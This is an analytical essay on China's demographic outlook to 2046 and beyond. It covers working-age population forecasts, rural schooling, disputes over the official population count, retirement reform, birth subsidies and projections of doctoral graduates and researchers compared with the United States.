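China is projected to lose 238 million people of working age by 2050, more than the entire American working-age population, but it would still have over three times as many as the United States. The ratio is projected to fall to two to one by 2075, though that depends on births that have not happened yet. Births are already close to that ratio, with 7.92 million in China in 2025 and about 3.6 million in the United States.

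In *A U.S.-China tech tie is a big win for China*, Weinberg argues that China could overtake the United States in technology by first raising its output per person. China now has about four times as many people as the United States and about a quarter of the output per person, so the two economies are similar in size. If China had three times the population and two-thirds of the output per person, its economy would be twice as large. Research budgets tend to follow GDP, so China could then outspend the United States on research and pull ahead. In this account, China can at first grow by spreading existing technology through its workforce, without inventing more than the United States. About 23 percent of Chinese workers are still in agriculture, compared with 1.5 percent of American workers.

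Smith argues in *China's demographics will be fine through mid-century* that the next two decades look manageable. People aged 5 to 15 in 2024 outnumber the generation just ahead of them because many are grandchildren of those born in the baby boom of the 1960s and 1970s. As they start work, they will slow the fall in the working-age population. Smith expects China's dependency ratio in 2030 to be as good as Japan's at the height of its economic boom, and to reach Japan's 2020 level only around 2050. Later retirement and the rise in college enrolment, from 26.5 percent of the age group in 2010 to 60.2 percent in 2023, should offset much of the remaining loss.

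Smith expects ageing to hurt China after 2050, and he doubts that automation has so far made up for ageing's effect on productivity. But he rejects the reasoning behind *Danger Zone*, because if China's position will not get much worse for 25 years, its leaders have no demographic reason to rush into a war. He still worries that they might panic.

Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, base a general theory of great-power competition on the argument from size in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Underestimating China* (2025). They distinguish size from scale, which is the ability to turn size into efficiency and output. A large home market lets companies spread their costs over more sales and undercut foreign rivals, and a large population contains more talented people. They argue that smaller countries can lead for a while by industrialising first,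 but that larger ones overtake them once the methods spread.

Their main example is Britain, whose share of world manufacturing halved between 1870 and 1910. British steel output doubled in that time to 6.5 million tons, while American output grew to 23 million. Doshi adds in *Allied Scale*, an interview with Schneider, that the United States became the leading manufacturer before it became the leading scientific power. He expects China to follow the same order, because people who run factories learn things they cannot get from published research. China already installs half of the world's new industrial robots.

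### How much size can do

China had several times as many people as the United States throughout the twentieth century and was much poorer and weaker for nearly all of it. Size helps only when productivity is similar, as Campbell and Doshi themselves say. Similarly, India now has more people than China, but by Marois and colleagues' 2024 measure its skill-weighted labour force will be less than half of China's for the next two decades and will not catch up until about 2070.

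Weinberg's example therefore depends on China closing most of the gap in output per person. To go from a quarter of the American level to two-thirds by 2050, China's output per person would have to grow about 4 percentage points a year faster than America's for 25 years. Campbell and Doshi prefer to compare the economies at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China. On that measure, China's output per person is nearly a third of the American level and would have to grow about 3 points a year faster. China would have to keep up roughly its present pace of growth for a generation. Rhodium Group instead expects the American economic lead to widen over the next decade.

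Doshi's estimate of when ageing will begin to hurt China has also moved closer. In the 2025 interview Doshi put the strategic harm about 20 years away, or about 2045. A year later, Doshi wrote in *Balancing a Bigger China* that demographic decline might have no significant effect for another ten to fifteen years, which points to a date between 2036 and 2041. That is well inside the period in which China hopes to reach the frontier.

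The bulge of young people that Smith, Campbell and Doshi rely on is also temporary. Its members were born from about 2012 to 2017, so those who earn doctorates will mostly finish between 2040 and 2045. The cohorts born after them are much smaller.

Campbell and Doshi argue that the United States might match China if it acts with allies. *America alone can’t match China. With allies, it just might* (2025), which restates their argument in The Salt Lake Tribune, counts a coalition of the United States, Europe, Japan, India and others that has more than twice China's GDP at purchasing power parity and half of the world's manufacturing, against China's third. If size decides the contest, the coalition has the advantage whenever its members act together. But several of them are ageing quickly too, and they would have to share technology and markets far more than they do now.

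### Poor schooling in the countryside

Scott Rozelle, a development economist at Stanford, disputes the claim that China's workforce is well educated. Rozelle (2023) told a US congressional commission that 78 percent of workers in rich countries have been to high school, compared with 72 percent in countries that recently grew from middle to high income and 36 percent in countries that got stuck at middle income. *Tracking China's economic path*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), puts China's share at only 30 percent in 2015. The Central University of Finance and Economics (CUFE) in Beijing estimates it at 39.8 percent in 2018, with 52.7 percent in cities and 20.7 percent in the countryside. Both national estimates are far below the 72 percent in countries that recently became rich.

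Rozelle worries that when wages rise and simple factory work moves to cheaper countries, workers without a high-school education will struggle to learn new jobs, so their pay will stagnate. They would then spend less, unemployment and crime would rise, and investors would leave, making all of these problems worse. A country in this position would have less money for frontier technology even if it had excellent laboratories.

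The problem begins in childhood. Rozelle and his co-author Natalie Hell estimated that about a quarter of rural children had anaemia, a shortage of iron in the blood that makes it hard to concentrate, and that 40 percent of those in southern China had intestinal worms. The China Project's *‘Invisible China’* also cites a 2014 study in central China in which rural primary pupils were more than two grades behind urban pupils in maths. About two-thirds of Chinese children have a rural household registration, or *hukou*, which limits their access to city schools and services. The primary pupils of 2014 are now aged about 18 to 24 and will be in mid-career in 2046.

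Demographers on the other side reply that Rozelle's figures cover the whole workforce, including older people who left school decades ago and will soon retire. Younger workers have much more education, so the average will keep rising as older workers leave. This addresses the years of schooling but not what children learned in those years. Marois and colleagues argue that their weights account for quality indirectly. If high schools taught very little, employers would pay people who had attended them hardly more than people who had not, but in China they pay clearly more.

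Recent evidence partly supports using wages in this way. *From farm schools to city factories* (Hanushek, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared rural migrants who worked in the same city but went to school in different provinces. Each extra year of school raised pay more for migrants from some provinces than others, and the differences closely matched the provinces' test scores. Wages therefore do reflect what schools teach, but school quality varies a good deal between provinces, and a national average weight hides that variation.

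China also has untapped talent among rural children, who are poorly schooled. In the extreme case where only the urban third of children have any chance of becoming scientists, a cohort of 16 million has about 5 million candidates. A cohort of 8 million in which every child had the same chance would have 8 million. Better rural schools and health care could therefore offset much of the fall in births, but only through children young enough to benefit, who would reach research careers in the 2040s.

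### What wages leave out about research

The education weights were designed to measure support for dependants, and they are a weak measure of capacity for frontier technology. A two-year accounting diploma and a doctorate in physics both count as postsecondary education, with a weight of 2.03. If China doubled its number of chip designers by moving graduates out of accounting, the weighted ratio would stay the same.

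Salaries also leave out much of the value of research, because a company pays an engineer roughly what the work is worth to the company, not what others gain from the idea. Marois and colleagues acknowledge that their 2024 measure includes only productivity gains from education, not those from new technology. Their results are good evidence that China can support its old people for longer than the ordinary ratio implies, but weaker evidence that it will produce more discoveries.

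The weights may also shrink as education spreads. The 2021 study kept them fixed until 2070, but the same team found in 2024 that an extra year of school raises income by less in countries where most people are well educated. By their estimates, a graduate earns about 4.3 times as much as someone with only primary education in a country that averages 10 years of schooling, and about 3.3 times as much in one that averages 13. Replacing a poorly educated retiree with a graduate would then add about a quarter less than before.

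Gu and colleagues describe credential inflation in China, where diplomas are already increasing faster than the jobs that need them, and point to rising graduate unemployment and a new push for vocational training. They therefore measured the skill content of jobs instead of years of education. Their measure rose steadily until 2020, so credential inflation had not stopped the spread of skilled work by then, but the data end before the most recent rise in graduate numbers. The surplus of graduates shows that China is not yet short of educated young people, but its more immediate problem is creating enough skilled jobs for them.

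## How reliable the population forecasts are

Both sides of the argument rely on population forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s, and some parts of those forecasts are far more certain than others. Demographers start with the number of people of each age today, subtract the deaths they expect within the year, adjust for migration and move everyone else up by a year. Then they estimate how many children women will have and add the babies at age zero. They repeat this twenty times to forecast the population twenty years from now.

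Deaths and migration cause only small errors in forecasts of the population under 60, because few people that age die in any year and few people move to or from China. Births are much harder to forecast. When China ended the one-child policy, forecasters expected 14.33 million births in 2025, almost twice the actual number, according to Yi (2026) in *Can China reverse its demographic decline?*. In 2019, United Nations demographers expected the population to start falling about ten years later than it did, according to Yi (2022) in *Chinese Population Smaller Than Stated and Shrinking Fast*. However, errors in forecasting births don't affect forecasts of the working-age population until 16 years later, and they take longer to affect forecasts of the number of researchers.

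### Who will be of working age in 2046

Everyone who will be 20 or older in November 2046 is already alive. The table gives a rough estimate of the population aged 16 to 59 then. The first row starts from the 2020 census and the second from the 232 million children under 16 whom the National Bureau of Statistics of China counted in its 2025 survey. Both rows allow for deaths before 2046. The last two rows assume that births stay at the 2025 level.

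| Born | Age in November 2046 | People (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| November 1986 to October 2009 | 37–59 | about 400 |
| November 2009 to October 2025 | 21–36 | about 230 |
| November 2025 to October 2026 | 20 | about 8 |
| November 2026 to October 2030 | 16–19 | about 32 |
| Total | 16–59 | about 670 |

The working-age population would fall by 21 percent, from 852 million to about 670 million. Within that total, future births can change only the number of people aged 16 to 19. If births halved from late 2026, the total would be 16 million lower, about 2 percent. If they doubled, it would be 32 million higher, about 5 percent. Either way, China would have about 640 million people aged 20 to 59, compared with about 790 million in 2025.

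The working-age population shrinks faster after 2035. It falls by about 65 million in the ten years to 2035, when the people turning 16 come from the fairly large cohorts born from 2010 to 2019. It falls by nearly 120 million in the following eleven years, because the new entrants were born after births collapsed.

The number of old people per 100 people of working age is almost as predictable. Rhodium Group's figures imply it will rise from about 23 in 2024 to 29 in 2030 and 36 in 2035. Everyone counted here has already been born, so only deaths and migration could change these numbers much.

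### Why forecasts of the total differ

Forecasts of the whole population disagree much more. The United Nations published its latest edition, *World Population Prospects 2024*, before births fell sharply in 2025. Its central forecast, the medium variant, shows China's population falling from 1,416.1 million in 2025 to 1,412.9 million in 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of China* (2026). An automated news summary, AllMind's *China Is Set To Lose a Population the Size of California*, gives the loss under this forecast as 17.9 million by 2030.

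Two other forecasts are milder. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, expects the population to fall by 0.2 percent a year over the next decade. The *Country Profile* from the University of Denver's Pardee Center for International Futures projects a fall from 1,419 million in 2026 to 1,409 million in 2030. Rhodium Group expects a much steeper decline, of nearly 60 million people between 2026 and 2035.

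| Forecast | Average loss per year | Assumption about births |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, medium variant | 3.6 million (to 2030) | Fertility rate recovers slowly from about 1.0 |
| Rhodium Group | nearly 6 million (to 2035) | 7.92 million every year |
| Planning agency | about 2.8 million (next ten years) | Not known |
| Pardee Center | 2.5 million (to 2030) | About 10.4 million a year |

The Pardee Center forecasts a mild population decline because it assumes too many births. It uses about 7.4 births per 1,000 people, but the 2025 rate was 5.63, according to Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026). The difference is about 2.5 million births a year.

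Rhodium Group's high figure comes mostly from a projected rise in deaths. People born in the 1950s baby boom are now reaching 73, about the average age at death in China. Rhodium Group applied 2024 death rates at each age to the ageing population and found that deaths would rise from 11.3 million in 2025 to around 15 million a year by 2035. If births stay at 7.92 million, the population will then shrink by 7.6 million a year.

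Death rates at each age usually fall over time, and United Nations demographers assume they will keep falling. A fall of 1 percent a year in China would mean about 8 million fewer deaths over the decade than Rhodium Group expects. Rhodium's assumption about births is more reasonable than its assumption about deaths. Judging by the 2020 census, the number of women aged 25 to 34 will fall by only about 5 percent by 2035, so births could stay near their present level if fertility holds steady. A loss of 50 to 60 million people looks more likely than the planning agency's figure.

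The planning agency's rate implies a loss of about 28 million people in ten years. Using Rhodium Group's figures for deaths, limiting the loss to that number would require about 11 million births a year, 40 percent more than in 2025. If births stayed at their 2025 level, deaths would have to average 10.7 million a year, fewer than in 2025, even though the number of old people is growing quickly. The population already fell by 0.24 percent in 2025.

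Forecasts have gone out of date quickly. Early in 2024 the Economist Intelligence Unit, a forecasting company, expected China's population to fall by 20 million by 2035, according to the South China Morning Post's *With 20 million fewer people projected by 2035* (2024). The population fell by almost a quarter of that number in the next two years.

The United Nations also publishes a low variant, which uses the same death rates and migration as the medium one but assumes that fertility ends up half a child per woman lower. Because the medium rate is close to 1.0, that roughly halves births. Yi (2026) puts the actual rate for 2025 at probably 0.9, a little below the medium path. The two variants differ enormously by the end of the century, when even the medium one shows a loss of 786 million people (Sun 2024, *China's population facing largest absolute population loss, UN says*). But they start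 to differ only in 2024, so they project the same number of people aged 23 and over in 2046.

The disagreement about deaths hardly affects forecasts of the workforce either, because most of the people concerned are old. But if death rates fall faster than Rhodium Group assumes, the population will shrink less and the state will have more pensions to pay.

### Whether China overstates its population

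All these forecasts start from official counts or from estimates that rely on them. Yi Fuxian, a senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and a longtime critic of the one-child policy, believes the counts are far too high. Yi's *How Chinese officials inflated the nation's birth rate and population size* (South China Morning Post, 2020) put the population at the end of 2019 at 1.279 billion, 121 million below the official figure, and births that year at about 10 million, compared with an official 14.65 million. More recently, Yi has estimated the overcount at 130 million or more, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *A 'tofu-dreg' edifice*.

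Unlike the dispute about future fertility, this one could matter a lot by 2046. Yi thinks the false entries are mostly people supposedly born after 1990, who would be 55 or younger in 2046. If 130 million of these people do not exist, the working-age population that year will be about 540 million, a fifth smaller than in the table above.

According to Yi's *China's demographic manipulation* (Asialink), the 2000 and 2010 censuses implied fertility rates of 1.22 and 1.18. Officials raised these to 1.8 and 1.63 because primary schools reported more pupils than the censuses could account for. But Yi argues that local authorities often report 20 to 50 percent more pupils than they have, because they receive a subsidy for each one.

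In a 2023 article, Yi tested this on the children born in 2000. Official figures recorded 17.7 million births, and 17.5 million children later entered first grade. But the 2000 census counted only 13.8 million infants, and only 14.3 million pupils reached ninth grade. Some rural children had dropped out by then, but official figures put the share who completed nine years of school at about 93 percent, so dropping out explains less than half of the gap between first and ninth grade.

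The 2020 census supports Yi on this point. The bureau's records show about 96 million births from 1996 to 2000, but the census counted only 75 million people aged 20 to 24. Deaths and study abroad explain only a small part of the difference. The birth figures for the late 1990s are therefore probably too high by a fifth or more, and estimates based on them overstate the number of Chinese people now in their late twenties.

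Yi's larger claim does not follow from this, because the official population total rests on census counts, not on the old birth records. For Yi to be right, the censuses would have to include more than 100 million people who do not exist. The 2010 census, at least, undercounted children. It found 160.9 million born from 2000 to 2010, while later official figures gave 172.5 million, as Fortune (2021) reported. Some parents had hidden children born in breach of the one-child policy until the children needed a school place.

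YuWa, a Chinese think tank that campaigns for more births, reached a similar conclusion with data from seven censuses and several surveys. It estimated the annual births and death rates that best fit all the counts together. In its report, which Cowhig (2026) translated in part, YuWa finds that censuses and surveys tend to miss young children. It puts births in 2025 at 8.05 million, slightly above the official figure. YuWa wants the government to do more about the decline, so it has no obvious reason to hide it, but it depends on the same official data as everyone else.

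For recent years, separate records agree fairly well:

- **Survey.** After its 2025 survey the bureau checked its own work, concluded that it had missed 0.72 percent of the population and added about 10 million people to make up for this. Its count of children under 15, at 214 million, is within about 1 percent of the births recorded over the previous fifteen years.
- **Primary schools.** Schools admitted 14.617 million new pupils in 2025, according to the Italian Trade Agency. Most were born in late 2018 or in 2019, when official births ran at about 15 million a year. If Yi's figure of 10 million for 2019 were right, schools would have overstated their intake by almost half. The intake has also fallen by 22 percent since 2023, according to Caixin Global's *China's Baby Bust Hits Primary Schools as Enrollment Plunges* (2026), so schools have not hidden the decline in births.
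- **Kindergartens.** Enrolment was 32.3 million in 2025, and official births for the matching years come to about 34 million.
- **Child benefit.** By August 2026 the government had paid benefits for more than 25 million children under three, according to Xinhua's *China fosters birth-friendly environment with better services* (2026). Official births from 2023 to 2025 total 26.5 million.

Yi could answer that local officials have reason to inflate all of these numbers, since funding is allocated per child. That might explain part of the school figures, but it is harder to believe that schools, kindergartens and benefit offices would all inflate their numbers by amounts that match the birth records. The bureau's own response was less useful. Its head accused Yi on national television of creating rumours, and the website of the *People's Daily* put Yi's conclusion third on a list of the top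 ten rumours of 2019.

The official population total is probably within a few percent of the true figure, though the number of people born in the 1990s is more doubtful than the number of children. If Yi is right, China has fewer workers, but each is more productive than people think. Baker, an American economist, points out that output per person would be about 10 percent higher if the same GDP were shared among 1.28 billion people.

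### Later retirement and the legal workforce

A higher birth rate cannot add adults to the population of 2046, but the government can change how many adults count as too old to work by raising the retirement age. The labour ministry studied this as early as 2005, according to NPC Observer's *Delaying Retirement via Procedural Shortcut*, but the legislature passed the reform only in September 2024. The increase is being phased in from January 2025 to 2040.

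For men and for women in office jobs, the legal retirement age rises by one month for every four months later they were born. For women in manual jobs, it rises by one month for every two months. A man born in January 1970, for example, reaches it at 61 years and 4 months, in May 2031, instead of at 60, in January 2030. A woman in a manual job born in January 1980 reaches it at 52 years and 7 months instead of 50.

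The RAND simulation mentioned earlier counts the people in each cohort who are below their legal retirement age, with and without the reform. By 2035, the reform adds 48 million people. This offsets about three-quarters of the 65 million decline in the group aged 16 to 59 over the same years, so the legal workforce stays roughly flat until then.

The effect of raising the retirement age peaks in 2043, three years after the last increase. By then the added working years apply to men aged 60 to 62 and women aged 50 to 57, many of them from the large cohorts of the 1980s and early 1990s. More than half of the 67 million people added to the legal workforce by that year would be women. But the reform adds only 19 million people between 2035 and 2043, while the group aged 16 to 59 shrinks by roughly 10 million a year, so the legal workforce falls quickly from the mid-2030s.

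These figures count people below the legal retirement age, and the number who work could be quite different. People who have paid into the pension fund for long enough can retire up to three years early, though not before the old legal age, so a man in 2040 can still retire at 60. Those who retire early get a smaller pension, and nobody yet knows how many will do so.

The retirement age also has little effect on farmers and people in casual jobs. Rural pensions are meagre, as BusinessWorld notes, so many country people work into their late sixties regardless of the legal retirement age. Raising that age adds them to the official workforce without increasing the amount of work done. City employees may want to stay on when their employers prefer younger staff, and many Chinese job advertisements set an age limit of 35. According to RAND, the value of the reform depends on how many older people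 take part, on demand for their work and on AI.

If 40 percent of the 48 million extra people in 2035 would have worked anyway and 25 percent stop work despite the reform, the true gain would be about 17 million workers, or 2 percent of the working-age population. The effects on growth and saving depend on this gain, not on the 48 million added by law.

### What the birth subsidies have achieved

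Besides paying the child benefit, Beijing has made the last year of kindergarten free. The benefit costs about 90 billion yuan a year, less than 0.1 percent of GDP. A family receives 10,800 yuan over three years, about 2 percent of the 538,000 yuan that YuWa estimated in 2024 as the average cost of raising a child to adulthood.

Births fell by 17 percent in 2025, but this is little evidence of whether the subsidy works, because the government announced it in July 2025 and almost every baby born that year was conceived earlier. Births in 2026 will be the first real test. Older measures give little reason for optimism. RAND's *China Is Trying to Boost Fertility. It's Not Working* (2025) describes local efforts to raise births as uneven and largely ineffective, and suggests that governments do better to help people who already want children by making child care and housing cheaper.

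Marriages are an early sign of births, since most first children in China arrive within a few years of a wedding. The rise in registrations in 2025 may lift births a little in 2026 and 2027, but registrations have since fallen again. Couples registered 4.65 million marriages in the first nine months of 2026, the fewest for that period in 18 years, and the decline steepened from 6 percent in the first quarter to 15 percent in the third, according to Yicai Global's *New Marriages in China Sink to 18-Year Low in First Nine Months* (2026).

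Even a strong rebound in births would come too late to help research before 2046, because a child born in 2027 who earns a doctorate at 28 will do so in 2055. If subsidies somehow raised births by 2 million a year from 2027, China would have about 38 million more children by the end of 2045, nearly all of them still in school or too young for school. Their parents and the state would be paying for them while the large cohorts born in the 1970s and early 1980s retire.

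## How many researchers China will have

China's births fell sharply too recently to reduce the number of new researchers much before the mid-2040s. Until then, the supply of new researchers depends mainly on how many young people choose doctoral study and how many of them find research jobs. The fall in births will reduce the number of undergraduates first, then engineers with a bachelor's degree, and people with doctorates only at the end of the period.

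### University students up to 2046

China's university-age population, people aged 18 to 22, is forecast to grow from 79.4 million in 2025 to 91.3 million in 2034, then shrink by 31 percent between 2035 and 2040, or about 5.5 million people a year. The forecast is from *Prediction of Higher Education-Age Population Changes at the Provincial Level in China*, by Hu, Gong and Duan (2026) at Renmin University in Beijing. The journalist Zhang (2026) reports its national figures in *China's Shifting Demographics Set to Reshape College Admissions*.

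Official birth figures give almost the same result. People aged 18 to 22 in 2034 were born from 2012 to 2016, when China recorded 91.9 million births. The corresponding total falls from 89.9 million for 2035 to 62.1 million for 2040, a drop of 31 percent. If births stay at their 2025 level until 2028, about 41 million people will be of university age in 2046, less than half the peak.

The education minister, Huai Jinpeng, expects an earlier peak. *China's primary school population peaks, middle school to follow* (Zou, 2025) reports his statement that primary school numbers peaked in 2023 and that middle schools would follow in 2026, high schools in 2029 and higher education in 2032. These dates are three years apart because they follow the same children, born around 2012 to 2014, through school. Renmin's date is later because it uses a wider age band. The three consecutive birth years with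 the most people are 2012 to 2014, who are aged 18 to 20 in 2032, while the five with the most are 2012 to 2016, who are aged 18 to 22 in 2034. The narrower band suits a count of students because slightly more than half of new students now enter vocational colleges, where most courses last three years. Both dates come from the same births, so the gap between them makes no difference to the supply of researchers.

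The number of students also depends on the share who enrol. China measures this with the gross enrolment rate, which divides the number of higher education students of any age by the population aged 18 to 22. The education ministry's statistical bulletin for 2025, *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026), gives a rate of 61.3 percent and a total of 48.7 million students. *The Scale and Structure of Higher Education and Public Educational Funding* (Yue and Qiu, 2021) proposed targets of about 60 percent for 2025, 67 percent for 2030 and 75 percent for 2035. China met the 2025 target, but the rate has risen by only about half a percentage point a year since 2023. Reaching 67 percent by 2030 would take more than one point a year. Zhang reports that some vocational students now go straight to work because a diploma no longer guarantees an office job. Registrations for the university entrance exam have fallen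 two years running, from 13.42 million in 2024 to 12.9 million in 2026.

Even with 75 percent enrolment, China would have about 67 million students in 2035, 47 million in 2040 and 31 million in 2046. Higher enrolment can delay the fall in student numbers but not prevent it. An older forecast by He Zubin and Duan Wenxing of Guangxi Normal University predicted that enrolments would peak at about 70 million in 2035 and fall to about 42 million by 2050, according to Times Higher Education's *Ten years to prepare for demographic cliff edge, China warned* (2024). The 2050 figure now looks too high, because China will have only about 40 million people aged 18 to 22 that year if births stay near 8 million a year.

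The universities that train researchers will probably be the last to feel the decline. One researcher expects elite institutions to keep their numbers or even grow while others shrink. Hu and colleagues see the greatest danger in populous provinces such as Henan and Shandong, which expanded higher education by building cheap vocational colleges. Beijing, whose universities award more than a quarter of the country's doctorates, will have almost twice as many people of university age in 2035 as in 2025.

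The number of college graduates each year is still growing. Zuo (2025) reported 12.22 million graduates in 2025 and an expected 12.7 million in 2026. Xinhua's *China expects to have 12.99 mln college graduates in 2027* (2026) reports that the ministry expects 12.99 million in 2027.

### From birth to doctorate

Someone born in 2016, the last year with close to 19 million births, will enter university in 2034, finish a first degree in 2038 and, if they earn a doctorate at 28, start research in 2044. The same calculation for other birth years shows when each cohort will start research. Estimating how many doctorates each cohort will earn requires two more numbers.

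The first number is the share of a cohort that starts a doctorate. Chinese universities admitted 201,600 doctoral students in 2025, and each birth year in the university age group had about 15.9 million people, so roughly 1.27 percent of a cohort now starts one. The second is the share who finish. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that for every 100 people who started a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), universities awarded 93 doctorates six years later. Multiplying the two gives 1.18 doctorates for every 100 people born.

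| Born | Births (millions) | First degree at 22 | Doctorate at 28 | Doctorates at the 2025 entry rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 15.9 | 2029 | 2035 | 187,000 |
| 2012 | 19.7 | 2034 | 2040 | 232,000 |
| 2016 | 18.8 | 2038 | 2044 | 222,000 |
| 2018 | 15.2 | 2040 | 2046 | 179,000 |
| 2020 | 12.0 | 2042 | 2048 | 142,000 |
| 2022 | 9.6 | 2044 | 2050 | 113,000 |
| 2025 | 7.9 | 2047 | 2053 | 93,000 |

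China awarded 112,900 doctorates in 2025. At the present entry rate, the yearly number would roughly double by 2040, start to fall after 2044 and return to its 2025 level around 2050.

Two of these assumptions could easily be wrong. Some students go straight from a first degree into a doctorate and finish at 26, while others finish at 30 or later. The entry rate has also changed a great deal. According to China's Ministry of Education's *Number of Students of Formal Education by Type and Level* (2021), universities admitted 116,047 doctoral students in 2020, about 0.77 percent of a cohort. The rate could rise further. Niu and Xiao (2025), in *What Drives the Transformation?*, cite a projection that about 2.3 percent of young adults in developed economies will take up doctoral study at some point in their lives. The next table shows how many doctorates China would award in 2046 under each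 combination of finishing age and entry rate.

| Age at doctorate | Born | Entry rate 0.77% (as in 2020) | Entry rate 1.27% (as in 2025) | Entry rate 2.3% (developed economies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 2020 | 86,000 | 142,000 | 257,000 |
| 28 | 2018 | 109,000 | 179,000 | 325,000 |
| 30 | 2016 | 135,000 | 222,000 | 402,000 |

The number of doctoral graduates falls below the 2025 figure only if the entry rate drops back to its 2020 level and students finish by 28. The entry rate matters more than the age at graduation, and the government largely controls that rate by setting doctoral quotas and paying much of the cost. Its education plan to 2035 calls for a higher proportion of doctoral students.

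China awarded 5.2 million ordinary bachelor's degrees in 2025, equal to about a third of the people who turn 22 in a year. If that share holds, the number would peak at around 6 million in the mid-2030s, still be close to that in 2038, and halve to about 3 million by 2046, when people born in 2024 turn 22. To award 5.2 million in 2046, China would have to give a bachelor's degree to 55 percent of that age group. Chip plants, robot makers and software companies hire very large numbers of engineers with a bachelor's or master's degree, so the fall in births will affect them some years before it affects research institutes.

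### Doctorates in China and the United States

In 2021, CSET projected that Chinese universities would award 77,179 STEM doctorates in 2025, which was 93 percent of the 83,134 students who had started in 2019, the last year of its enrolment data. CSET counts science, engineering, agriculture and medicine as STEM. Niu and Xiao report that these fields made up 78.84 percent of Chinese doctorates in 2022. If the share was the same in 2025, China awarded about 89,000 STEM doctorates that year, 15 percent more than projected. The projection would be right only if the share had dropped to 68 percent, which is unlikely in three years.

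The projection was too low partly because it allowed six years for every doctorate, even though it noted that most Chinese doctoral students reportedly finish in three to five. The rapid growth in admissions therefore reached the graduation figures sooner than projected. The same method applied to all fields would give about 108,000 doctorates in 2026, a number China had already passed in 2025.

Comparisons with the United States depend heavily on which subjects count. American figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a government agency. Its *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate, citizenship status, ethnicity* lists 58,131 American doctorates in 2024, and its *Distribution of graduate students, postdoctoral appointees, and doctorate-holding nonfaculty researchers* gives the number of doctoral students. NCSES's *The U.S.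 Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* compares the two countries using a definition that includes the social sciences. *America's Innovation Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, uses a narrower definition, apparently without the health sciences.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
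| Doctorates in all fields | 112,900 (2025) | 58,131 (2024) |
| STEM, with medicine | about 89,000 (2025, estimate) | about 40,000 (2025, CSET projection) |
| STEM, apparently without health sciences | 50,970 (2022) | 33,820 (2022) |
| Science and engineering, with social sciences | 53,000 (2022) | 45,000 (2023) |
| Doctoral students in science, engineering and health | about 594,000 (2025, estimate) | 312,148 (2024) |

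China's lead over America in doctorates ranges from less than a fifth to more than double, depending on which fields are counted. Including the social sciences narrows the gap because they are much more popular in America. Including medicine widens it, though many Chinese medical doctorates train people for clinical work. China's total has grown a great deal since 2022, so newer figures would show a larger lead under any of these definitions.

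Fast growth may have lowered the average quality of Chinese doctorates. Admissions have almost tripled since 2012, and Niu and Xiao point to weak supervision and underdeveloped courses. They also describe a growing range of professional doctorates, which train people to solve practical problems rather than do original research. These graduates may suit a chip company well, but they account for some of the growth, so the number of scientists is growing more slowly than the number of doctorates. However, Zwetsloot and colleagues found that 43 percent of Chinese doctorates in 2019 came from the country's most elite universities, and that most of the growth up to then had come from the better institutions.

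### How many people will work in research

The number of researchers also depends on how many retire. A man who earned a doctorate at 28 in 2011 will reach the new retirement age of 63 in 2046. China awarded 36,816 STEM doctorates in 2011, according to CSET's data, so at most about that many holders will retire in 2046. About 141,000 new holders will replace them at the 2025 entry rate, or about 68,000 using the lowest figure in the table above. A woman in an office job who earned her doctorate at 28 in 2016 will retire in 2046 at 58, and China awarded 42,312 that year, which is still fewer than 68,000. The number of people in China with a STEM doctorate will therefore keep growing throughout the period unless very large numbers emigrate.

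Most researchers in industry have no doctorate, so a wider count is also useful. Measured in full-time equivalents, OECD figures show roughly 2.6 million researchers in China and 1.6 million in the United States in the early 2020s. China has more than four times as many employed people, so the share of its workers in research is only about a third of the American share. If Chinese employment fell by a fifth by 2046, in line with the working-age population, China would need about 4.5 researchers per 1,000 workers, up from 3.6, to keep the total at 2.6 million. Many richer countries are already well above 4.5.

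China now has more people with doctorates than suitable jobs for them. *China's PhD Glut Drives Top Graduates to High School Teaching Jobs* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a secondary school in Shenzhen hired 21 teachers this year, five of them with doctorates, including engineers from Tsinghua and Cambridge. The yearly number of doctorates rose from 53,700 in 2014 to 97,200 in 2024, while universities offered only about 35,000 posts a year, according to a 2023 estimate. Some of the studies that Zwetsloot and colleagues reviewed suggest that most Chinese doctorate holders end up in jobs that involve little or no research. In the United States, too, fewer than half of doctorate holders do research.

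Peng, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, describes a survey of more than 24,000 university job postings that seems to contradict this. It found about five postdoctoral vacancies for every doctoral graduate looking for one. But postdoctoral posts are temporary, and many graduates prefer a permanent job outside research to a few insecure years in it. Universities can therefore lack junior staff even when there are too few long-term careers for graduates.

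China could draw on its surplus of doctorate holders to help offset the later decline. If 40 percent of new doctorate holders now go into research, raising that share to 60 percent would increase the number of new researchers by half without more births. This would require funding for more permanent posts and better pay.

### Small teams and rare talent

More researchers may not help much in fields where a few exceptional people do the most important work. The teams behind leading AI models have often been small by industry standards. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the roughly 200 people named on five papers by DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models surprised American competitors in early 2025. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned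 to China.

China awards more than 400 STEM doctorates a year for each of those 200 authors, enough to staff a team of that size many times over. The DeepSeek study is good evidence that Chinese universities can train people to work near the frontier of AI without sending them abroad first. It is weaker evidence about what it takes to lead, because DeepSeek trailed the best American laboratories and built partly on methods they had published. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually successful.

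A smaller cohort is harder to make up for when research depends on rare talent. Suppose the largest contributions come from the most gifted one in 10,000 people. A cohort of 18.8 million contains 1,880 of them, and a cohort of 7.9 million contains 790. Doubling the number of doctoral places would add few to the 790, because nearly all of them would have had a place anyway. China could find more such people among rural children who now get poor schooling, or attract them from abroad. The effect would again come late, because people born in 2025 who finish a doctorate at 28 will start research in 2053. A company that recruits at 22, however, would see the number of candidates begin to fall around 2040.

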